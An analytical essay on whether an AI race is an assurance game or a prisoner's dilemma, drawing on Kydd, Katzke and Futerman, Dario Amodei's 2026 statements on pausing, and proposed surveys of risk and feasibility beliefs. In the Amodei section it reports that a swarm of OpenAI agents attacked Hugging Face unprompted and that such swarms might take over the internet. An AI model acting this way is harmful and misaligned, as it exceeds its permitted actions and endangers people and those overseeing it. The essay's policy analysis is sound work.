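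Promises alone can't provide that confidence, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. In an earlier article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd finds that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is trustworthy. The rival then does something that 80% of trustworthy governments would do but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is trustworthy rises to 80%, well above the threshold. The dialogue and incident channel agreed in September 2026 required so little that most untrustworthy governments would probably have accepted them too, so they should raise that chance much less.

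Kydd's example of successful reassurance is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In the late 1980s, Gorbachev took a series of dramatic steps to disengage from Europe, many of them unilateral. An expansionist leader would not have taken these steps, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers that Soviet aims had changed.

An equivalent for AI might be to pause a large training run and let foreign inspectors confirm it. The pause would have to set the country back enough that a government bent on winning would refuse, but not so much that the country would be ruined if its rival didn't respond. Scholars disagree about whether well-meaning states can always find a signal like this. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that there is little empirical work on the question. If even a short lead in superintelligence were decisive,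 any pause a country could safely make might be too small to convince anyone.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, find that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. If American analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese data centre was training a forbidden model, and Washington retaliated without saying why, Beijing would see an unprovoked attack and might retaliate in turn. An incident channel could help, but only if the governments used it to share their suspicions.

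### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They grant the two assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Under those assumptions, a rival would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds.

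They consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, which they think unlikely because it would need such large data centres. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because China could erase the US lead by stealing the research and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't.

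If AI could give one side a decisive advantage, the winner would also be more likely to lose control of it. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A sudden leap would leave developers very little time to work out how to control the system.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint alone 0. With these values, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. *Against racing to AGI* finds the same kind of game, with 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for restraint alone.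 A mutual race is worth between 0 and 3, which puts the threshold below 60%.

None of these payoffs is based on evidence, and Katzke and Futerman's other example implies a far higher threshold. It assumes that if the United States builds superintelligence, it has a 10% risk of losing control and a 90% chance of a good outcome, and that a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control. The United States should then hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will too. This is still an assurance game, so people can agree on the type of game and disagree completely about whether there is enough trust to stop the race.

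Katzke and Futerman would be wrong about the game if a government preferred to build superintelligence even when certain its rival would not. It might be confident in its own scientists, or want supremacy more than safety. They assume that states mainly want to survive. Advocates of racing usually describe American motives this way, but it may not be true of every leader. They acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers learned to train superintelligence across scattered sites or with much less compute.

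The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, objects that building superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back can't retaliate after a rival succeeds. Nuclear weapons are different because a country can deter an attack by building them without firing them. On Ash's view, restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

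The essay argues that fear of losing can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct in its model, but the more a government fears losing, the more confident it must be that the other side will hold back before it does so itself. The table applies the threshold formula to the essay's model, assuming the two sides are evenly matched and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good.

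| Chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence | Confidence needed if losing is as bad as winning is good | Confidence needed if losing is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | No level is enough | No level is enough |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |

Fear of defeat raises the required confidence by up to about 15 percentage points in these cases. Fear of AI has a larger, opposite effect, since raising the estimate of doom from 15% to 30% lowers the required confidence by more than 35 percentage points in both columns.

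### Could a few people simply agree?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts suspects that people give up on coordination too easily. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that four of the people leading the AI race, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. She asks whether anyone really thinks that, if the four decided together to pause, they would be unable to win over the other people they needed or work out verification. China's leader would also have to agree, and Grace asks what the problem is there and whether the others really have nothing he wants.

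Her essay consists mostly of questions and doesn't show that the answers are encouraging, but it is useful because it pushes doubters to name a particular obstacle. The strongest objection is that most of these executives depend on others for their power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis need the support of investors, boards or a parent company, and that support may last only as long as they keep advancing AI. If one of them stopped, the company might replace him with someone who wouldn't. Musk has more control over his company but still needs outside capital.

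Events since April give Grace some support. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, Amodei and other AI company employees asked the American government for the means to slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of their statement. But the signatories also said that no company could slow down alone under competitive pressure, and they did not announce a pause of their own.

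Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits an assurance game as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that the others had stopped. A company's support for a government that could bind them all wouldn't show which game it is in, because it would have reason to want one in either.

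### Misjudging other people

The best evidence that people underestimate others' willingness to cooperate comes from climate policy. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. These countries produce 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the University of Bonn's announcement, *Global survey shows broad majority of global population supports climate action* (2024). Most national samples had about 1,000 people, chosen at random from residents aged 15 and over. Interviewers spoke to them by telephone in high-income countries and in person in low-income ones.

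Andre and colleagues found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and 89% wanted governments to do more. They also asked people to guess what share of their compatriots would give the 1%. Our World in Data reports that the average guess was 43% and that people guessed too low in every country. Someone who guessed 43% and would give only if at least two-thirds of others would, for example, would wrongly conclude that too few were willing.

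Psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic ignorance. It can make people too optimistic as well as too pessimistic. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites research finding that people both overestimate and underestimate public engagement.

The survey is weak evidence about rival states. People guessed about their own compatriots, not about foreigners or a hostile government. A citizen who pays while others don't loses 1% of their income, whereas a state that limits its AI development while others don't might lose its independence. Governments also have spies and diplomats to tell them what rivals intend, and they answer to industries and armed forces as well as to the public. Aschenbrenner cites the record of climate treaties as a reason to doubt AI treaties, which he considers much harder. Public support can far exceed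 what governments manage to agree on, as it does with the 89% who want more political action on climate.

There seems to be no comparable study of AI. Researchers would have to ask Americans and Chinese people whether they would accept a given limit, and how many people in each country they think would. The nearest evidence comes from an American survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, but a majority expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. Some of that majority may underestimate how many people want a pause, while others may know that support is high but doubt that governments or companies will respond.

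People in China may not agree with them, even privately. The Jamestown Foundation reported on a survey in which students at two elite Chinese universities leaned against a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems. Students don't make Chinese policy, but students like these may later build the country's AI or advise its government.

### When trust is the mistake

Kydd argues that the United States was initially trusting and that its growing suspicion of the Soviet Union was largely justified, because the Soviets may well have been expansionist. He does not think that mistrust is usually a misunderstanding, and his book rejects the view that the Cold War began with two powers that wanted only security and misread each other.

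Unfounded trust can also do more harm than unfounded doubt. In the assurance game at the start, suppose the true chance that a rival will hold back is 0.4. A government that believes it is 0.8 will hold back and get 1.6 on average, when racing would have brought 2.4. If the true chance is 0.8 and the government believes it is 0.4, it will race and get 2.8 instead of 3.2. The government therefore loses 0.8 through misplaced trust and 0.4 through misplaced doubt. But this comparison treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If one side's doubt spreads to the other, both race and get 2 instead of 4, a loss that makes doubt the more harmful mistake.

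Some rivals might exploit restraint however much they were trusted. If a government sees a 40% chance that it faces such a rival, the chance that its rival will hold back is at most 60%, and racing is the better choice even if every well-meaning rival would hold back. Reassuring speeches from Beijing or Washington would not change this unless they helped the listener distinguish well-meaning rivals from exploitative ones.

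In a prisoner's dilemma, changing expectations doesn't help, because even a government that is certain its rival will cooperate gains by cheating. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about the race to AGI. In Tan's model, each side races even when it expects a net loss, because letting the other go first would be worse. Voluntary pauses fail because they don't change the payoffs.

The two rivals may also face different incentives. Suppose, in the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that losing control of superintelligence would do twice as much harm as winning would do good. If the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty, two evenly matched states are in an assurance game. But if one is far enough ahead to win 88% of races on equal terms, the paper's formulas imply that the leader should pause and the follower should race, whatever each expects of the other.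 The leader would still win 62% of the time after slowing down for safety, while the follower's best hope is to cut corners on safety. If China were the follower, more American trust would do nothing to restrain its government.

In these cases a treaty has to change the payoffs before trust can help. If the threat of sanctions reduced the value of racing against a restrained rival from 5 to 3, the prisoner's dilemma would become the assurance game. Each government would then hold back if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

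## How can a belief about feasibility be told apart from a belief about risk?

Someone who calls an AI slowdown impossible may mean that rivals would never keep to one. They may also think AI is too safe to need slowing, or dislike what a slowdown would do to their country or company. People rarely separate these reasons in public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is useful to study because he fears catastrophe, runs a company that would have to slow down, and has discussed the subject every few months.

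### What Amodei was judging

| Date | What Amodei or Anthropic was judging | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | A pause agreed between the United States and China | Unlikely without very strong evidence of danger |
| January 2026 | Stopping or substantially slowing AI | "Fundamentally untenable" |
| June 2026 | A verified slowdown by leading laboratories in several countries | Probably good, if it were possible |
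| September 2026 | Pacing, starting with companies in democracies | Necessary |
| November 2026 | Stopping or pausing AI development | "Both infeasible and undesirable" |
| December 2026 | A global, verifiable pause that includes China | Worth doing, but the chances are "very low" |

Amodei was judging different things over the year, so the changes in the last column don't show that he wavered. Someone can consistently think that American companies could slow down together and that China would never join a pause.

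In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that powerful AI is simple to make for anyone with enough data and computing power. If companies in democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. This argument is mostly about feasibility because it concerns agreement and enforcement.

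In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors. Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the company's view that slowing down, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing." Anthropic's two conditions were that several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each verify that the others had stopped.

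Anthropic was hardly more hopeful about feasibility in June than Amodei had been in January. It said that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued in secret might gain the lead. It also pointed out that the inspections behind the 1987 missile treaty took decades to develop. But it now explicitly preferred to slow down if others would. Gordon Goldstein notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's discussion, although he thinks a global pause is unachievable without Beijing. Readers therefore couldn't tell how likely Anthropic thought it was that anyone would meet its conditions.

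The open letter that Amodei and other AI company employees signed in July, "Pacing the Frontier," also expressed a conditional preference. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

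A signature on that letter is weak evidence of how feasible the signer thinks international pacing is. Someone who gave it a 5% chance could sign in the hope that better tools would raise the chance to 20%, and someone who gave it 80% could sign because the tools would be needed soon. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds three claims in the letter: companies are close to automating AI research, automating it would be seriously risky, and preparing to pace it is a good response. None of these is an estimate of whether China would agree. IFP concludes that the first claim has some support from data and that the other two rest more on qualitative argument.

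### New evidence of danger, and a use for the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

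Both reasons concern risk, and neither suggests that Beijing had become more willing to hold back or that inspectors had become better at finding hidden chips. Amodei also proposed less than the slowing he had dismissed in January. His plan would begin with outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and governments would finally try to coordinate with authoritarian states "to the extent this is possible." Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei had mainly become more frightened and proposed something easier, though a reader who saw only "untenable" in January and "we must slow" in September might conclude that he had become more hopeful about cooperation.

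Amodei also gave a reason that concerns neither feasibility nor risk. He thinks the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. Current models do show what can go wrong, and he thinks spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

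A person's policy can change with how useful they think a pause would be, even if their perceived risk and perceived feasibility stay the same. In the decision model from earlier, if racing carries a 30% chance of catastrophe and a pause would leave that chance at 30%, an adviser needs to be 98% confident in the agreement before seeking it. If a pause would cut the chance to 5%, the adviser needs to be only 62% confident. An adviser who gave the agreement a 75% chance in both 2023 and 2026 would oppose a pause in 2023 if they then thought it would leave the risk at 30%, and support the same pause in 2026 if they had come to think it would cut the risk to 5%.

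In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop "infeasible" and gives three brief reasons for rejecting it: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. The benefits bear on whether a stop is desirable, and the claim about safety bears on risk. The worry about authoritarian states comes closest to feasibility, because it assumes they would not stop. But it also depends on how bad their victory would be, which is a separate quantity in the decision model. Amodei adds that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop." He evidently thinks his own company could stop, so the infeasible part must be getting everyone else to stop.

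Amodei's clearest statement, a 6 December post on X, gives separate answers on whether he wants an agreement and whether he expects one. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes it at length. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a worldwide pause if China took part and others could verify it. He called the chances very low, especially of making the pause last, but added that "we should try."

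In November he called a stop in general "undesirable," and in the December post, only weeks later, he was judging a pause that everyone would keep. Someone who wants only the second can truthfully make both statements, so the post need not be a reversal.

Amodei's doubt about an extended pause may matter less than it seems. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, the same amount of time he hoped for in September. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pause begins, and that if it does, it has a 50% chance of lasting two years and a 10% chance of lasting ten. The overall chance is then 5% for a two-year pause and 1% for a ten-year pause. Someone who mainly wants time for research should judge feasibility by the 5% figure.

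Amodei considers a "global slowdown" more realistic than a pause. As International Business Times reports, he expects democracies to regulate themselves, while export controls, better security and action against distillation hold China back. China would also slow itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's political control. The slowdown would also include some restraint on military uses and measures such as incident hotlines, and only these require the two sides to agree. Most of the slowdown could therefore happen even if nobody thought it feasible for states to agree on a limit.

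Amodei did not change his mind about feasibility alone in any of these steps. To do so, he would have had to keep the same view of the danger, the same proposal and the same use for the time, but revise his estimate of feasibility because, say, inspectors had found a hidden training run in a trial. The September summit gave him one opportunity. He welcomed the incident hotline in a footnote to the November essay, but still called a stop infeasible.

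### Should both kinds of pessimism meet the same standard?

In January Amodei criticised people who are sure that AI will seek power and destroy humanity. He said they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On The Adolescence of Technology*). But Amodei's case against a slowdown was also an argument about incentives. He argued that states won't give up a valuable technology because they want it and nobody can force them to. If it is hard to predict from first principles how an AI will behave, it may be just as hard to predict how governments would behave in a situation none of them has faced.

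One could reply that we know much more about states than about superintelligence. Great powers have competed over weapons for centuries, and the record of arms control gives Amodei some reason for pessimism. But that record includes no weapon that both sides expected to destroy whoever built it, as treaty advocates expect superintelligence to do. It is therefore better evidence of how states treat ordinary military advantages than of how they would treat superintelligence.

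The same standard would require both kinds of pessimist to say what evidence would change their minds. Amodei did so in an early 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. He said a truly convincing demonstration that AI endangered human civilisation might lead the United States and China to cooperate, and told people who wanted a pause that "your number one task should be to develop that evidence." Without such evidence, he thought treaties might make things 10% safer, which would still be worth having.

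By that rule, the events of 2026 should have raised his estimate of feasibility. In September he described an incident that had convinced him of the need to slow down, but in December he still called the chances of a pause very low. The two positions are consistent if the incident alarmed him but not the people who would have to sign an agreement. A person's own fear affects what they should want, but the feasibility of an agreement depends on how afraid Washington and Beijing are. The Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed a call to slow down as fearmongering.

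A sceptic should also be able to name the obstacle they have in mind and explain how they know it exists. They might think that warnings have already reached every official who would listen, that China would refuse even a generous offer, or that nobody could detect a violation. These claims need different evidence. Amodei's remark that powerful AI is simple to make bears on the last claim, but it covers only part of the problem. The method may be simple, but the largest training runs still need enormous numbers of chips, which are what inspectors look for.

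thezvi faults Amodei for saying that others will go ahead regardless, and for warning people away from costly action. He also quotes Amodei's remark that believing doom to be inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief." Amodei doesn't apply that remark to slowing down, but it fits at least as well. When the head of a leading AI company tells governments that slowing down is untenable, they have less reason to attempt it, and the lack of an attempt then looks like confirmation. His later advice to try despite low odds avoids this problem.

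### When "infeasible" means "unwanted"

Calling a proposal infeasible is often easier than opposing it. Someone who opposes a treaty outright has to explain why they would accept the danger of a race, but they can avoid that question by saying a treaty would never work, and still sound as worried as its supporters. The claim is also hard to disprove, because the best test is a serious attempt, and people who think a treaty is hopeless won't make one.

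A company may also profit from what it says about feasibility. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was winning the AI race, had barely managed two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone believes a pause can't happen, such a company can keep growing without seeming reckless.

Critics have made the opposite accusation. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before the June warning. Fortune (2026) also reported the company's conditions for a pause. A pause that stopped everyone at their current level would preserve the leader's advantage, and a company that offers a pause nobody is likely to accept can look responsible without giving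 anything up.

Anthropic could gain from a race, from a pause, and from offering a pause that never comes. Since it would have a motive whatever it said, we can't use its motives to judge which statement is sincere. Nor would a motive show that the statement was false, because a company can profit from saying something true.

People's actions are better evidence. Someone who wants an agreement but considers it infeasible has a reason to help make it feasible, for example by funding inspection equipment or opening their own laboratories to a trial. Someone who doesn't want the agreement has no such reason, and might prefer that the equipment never worked. Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators in, which Amodei describes as the key to verifying any promise to pace, is evidence that he wants more than an excuse, but only modest evidence, because evaluators chosen by an American company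 would do little to reassure Beijing.

AsiaOne reports that Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. Gordon Goldstein says that new models appear about every four months. On that schedule, the wait would lengthen each cycle by little more than a tenth, and probably less, since people and older models can keep working in the meantime. The policy shows that Anthropic will accept some delay on its own, but reveals little about how much it would accept in a treaty.

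Preferences can influence even honest people's beliefs. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI, and anyone who agrees has a reason to dislike an agreement that lets China catch up. They may examine the obstacles to such an agreement more carefully than the ways around them. Treaty advocates face the opposite pressure, because someone who thinks only a treaty can save their children will find it painful to believe that treaties fail. An interviewer can't remove these pressures but can ask questions that reveal them.

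### What surveys and forecasts usually measure

Most questions about limits on AI measure support (whether people want a policy) or expectation (what they think will happen), and feasibility is different from both. The Future of Life Institute's survey of American adults measured support with a question about an immediate pause, and expectation with a question about whether someone would develop superhuman AI anyway.

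Two people can share an expectation for opposite reasons. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington and Beijing will seriously attempt a halt, and a 60% chance that the attempt would work. Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that they will try and a 10% chance that it would work. Both put the chance of a successful halt at 6%, and would give the same answer if asked how likely one is. But Ana should support a campaign to get governments to try, while Ben should fund inspection research.

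Whether people support a policy similarly doesn't show what they believe about risk or feasibility. The students at two elite Chinese universities who leaned against a worldwide six-month pause might have thought that AI was safe, that other countries would cheat, or that China needed the time to catch up. In GovAI's survey experiment, reading about an arms race may have made Americans more afraid of one, more hopeful about cooperating with China, or both, and their choice between policies can't show which.

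Forecasting questions usually ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so they also measure expectation. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 3% chance of being signed before 2030 might think that treaties are unworkable or that no president will propose one. Asking for the chance of success if governments try is better, but if Trump and Xi seriously attempt a halt, something has probably frightened them first. A forecaster who imagines that will give a higher number, and part of the increase will reflect a belief about risk.

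### Three questions

A questionnaire could avoid much of this by describing one agreement in detail and asking everyone about it. The example here is a five-year halt, in which all countries stop training AI systems more capable than today's and allow inspectors into their large data centres.

1. **Risk.** "Suppose no country agrees to any limit on AI. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that advanced AI kills at least a tenth of humanity or permanently takes control from people by 2050?"
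2. **Feasibility.** "Suppose the American and Chinese governments begin a serious effort to reach this agreement next year, as part of a trade deal and without any new AI accident. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that they sign it and that no country gains a decisive lead by breaking it during the five years?"
3. **Desirability.** "Suppose you knew for certain that every country would keep this agreement. How much would you want your country to join, from −5 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour)?"

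Mentioning a trade deal gives the governments a reason to negotiate that is unrelated to fear, and keeps respondents from answering that the two sides would never try. The desirability question rules out cheating, so anyone who still opposes the agreement must have a reason other than expecting it to fail. If someone had asked Amodei that question in November, his answer would have shown whether he considered a pause "undesirable" even if everyone complied.

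These questions would still not cover his argument about 2023. To measure how useful people think the agreement would be, an interviewer would need to ask how much the chance given in the risk question would fall if every country kept the agreement. A person who answered "not at all" might oppose the halt even if they were very afraid of AI and quite sure that states could enforce the halt.

Answers to the risk question also depend on how capable people expect AI to become. The Institute for Progress thinks some disagreements about pacing come from different predictions of how far companies can automate AI research and how much that would speed up progress. It reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while in a simple model from the research group METR, AI does over 99% of the tasks by 2032. Someone who expects neither might put the risk at 2%, then raise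 it to 40% if told to assume full automation. Researchers could ask the question with and without that assumption and see how much of the disagreement remains.

Respondents could interpret the word "pacing" differently in any of these questions. Under the Institute for Progress's proposed definition, governments would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and shift resources to safer work once a company crossed them. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. A respondent with this definition in mind might call pacing easy, while another who held the same views about China but pictured a near-halt might call it hopeless.

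### What pattern would show two beliefs?

If perceived risk and perceived feasibility are distinct, both hope and doubt about cooperation should be common among people who are afraid of AI and among people who aren't. Among people who gave the same answer about risk, the answer about feasibility should also help predict which policy they prefer. The decision model further predicts that feasibility will make the most difference among people who see a moderate chance of catastrophe.

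The two answers may still be correlated, since frightened governments might concede more, so the test is how strongly. People answer such questions inconsistently, which makes the measured correlation weaker than the correlation between the underlying beliefs. Suppose people answer each question twice, a month apart, and their two answers correlate at 0.6. Two different questions about the same belief would then also correlate at only about 0.6. A correlation of 0.3 between risk and feasibility would imply that the underlying beliefs correlate at about 0.5 (0.3 ÷ 0.6), which is low enough for many people to hold one without the other. A correlation of 0.55 would imply about 0.92, which would make it hard to argue that the two beliefs are separate.

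Researchers should not test this on campaigners, because support for an agreement depends on both beliefs. Suppose that people's estimates of feasibility are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and are unrelated to how afraid they are. Under the decision model, supporters of the agreement will then have an average feasibility estimate of 95% if they put the risk at 10%, 81% at a risk of 30%, 66% at 60%, and 54% at 90%. The average falls because people who are more afraid need less confidence in feasibility before they support the agreement. Someone who surveyed only supporters could wrongly conclude that fear makes people doubt treaties. A survey of the general public, or of AI researchers chosen without regard to their politics, would avoid this problem.

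An experiment would give stronger evidence than correlations. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of several texts or nothing, then compare each reading group's answers with those of the group that read nothing. If beliefs about feasibility and risk are distinct, the answers should differ roughly as follows.

| What the group reads about | Risk | Feasibility | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
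| Tests in which developers lost control of an AI system | Up | Little change | Up |
| A trial in which inspectors found most hidden training runs | No change | Up | No change |
| Medical treatments that a five-year halt would delay | No change | No change | Down |

Researchers can use the reading about medical treatments to test whether people say "infeasible" when they mean "unwanted." Delayed treatments might make a halt less attractive, but they don't make hidden chips any harder to find. If people who read about them lowered their feasibility answers by 10 points, some of what they called infeasibility would be dislike. An unpopular halt is also harder for governments to sustain, however, so researchers could ask separately about the chance that inspectors would catch a cheat, which depends little on the halt's popularity.

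The reading about lost control could also raise the feasibility answers if people assume that presidents see the same tests they do. Another group could read about the same tests with an added sentence saying that both governments have studied them and are not worried. If feasibility answers rose in the original group but not in this one, people would be treating fear as affecting cooperation only when leaders share it. Someone who held separate beliefs about risk and feasibility, and understood how they are connected, would answer this way.

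Such a study would be fairly cheap. If answers on the 100-point scales typically vary by about 25 points around the average, researchers need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Showing that a reading has no effect takes more people. Estimating the difference to within 3 points would require about 530 in each group, or about 2,650 across five groups.

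Forecasters can check parts of a feasibility estimate even if no government ever makes the attempt that would test the whole estimate. Someone who expects inspection to work could predict how many hidden training runs inspectors will find in a trial data centre. Someone who expects Washington and Beijing to agree on terms could predict whether either will report a serious accident through their new channel by the end of 2027. Jonas and Maria, who both gave a halt a 20% chance, would make different predictions about both events, and within a year or so one of them would have the better record.
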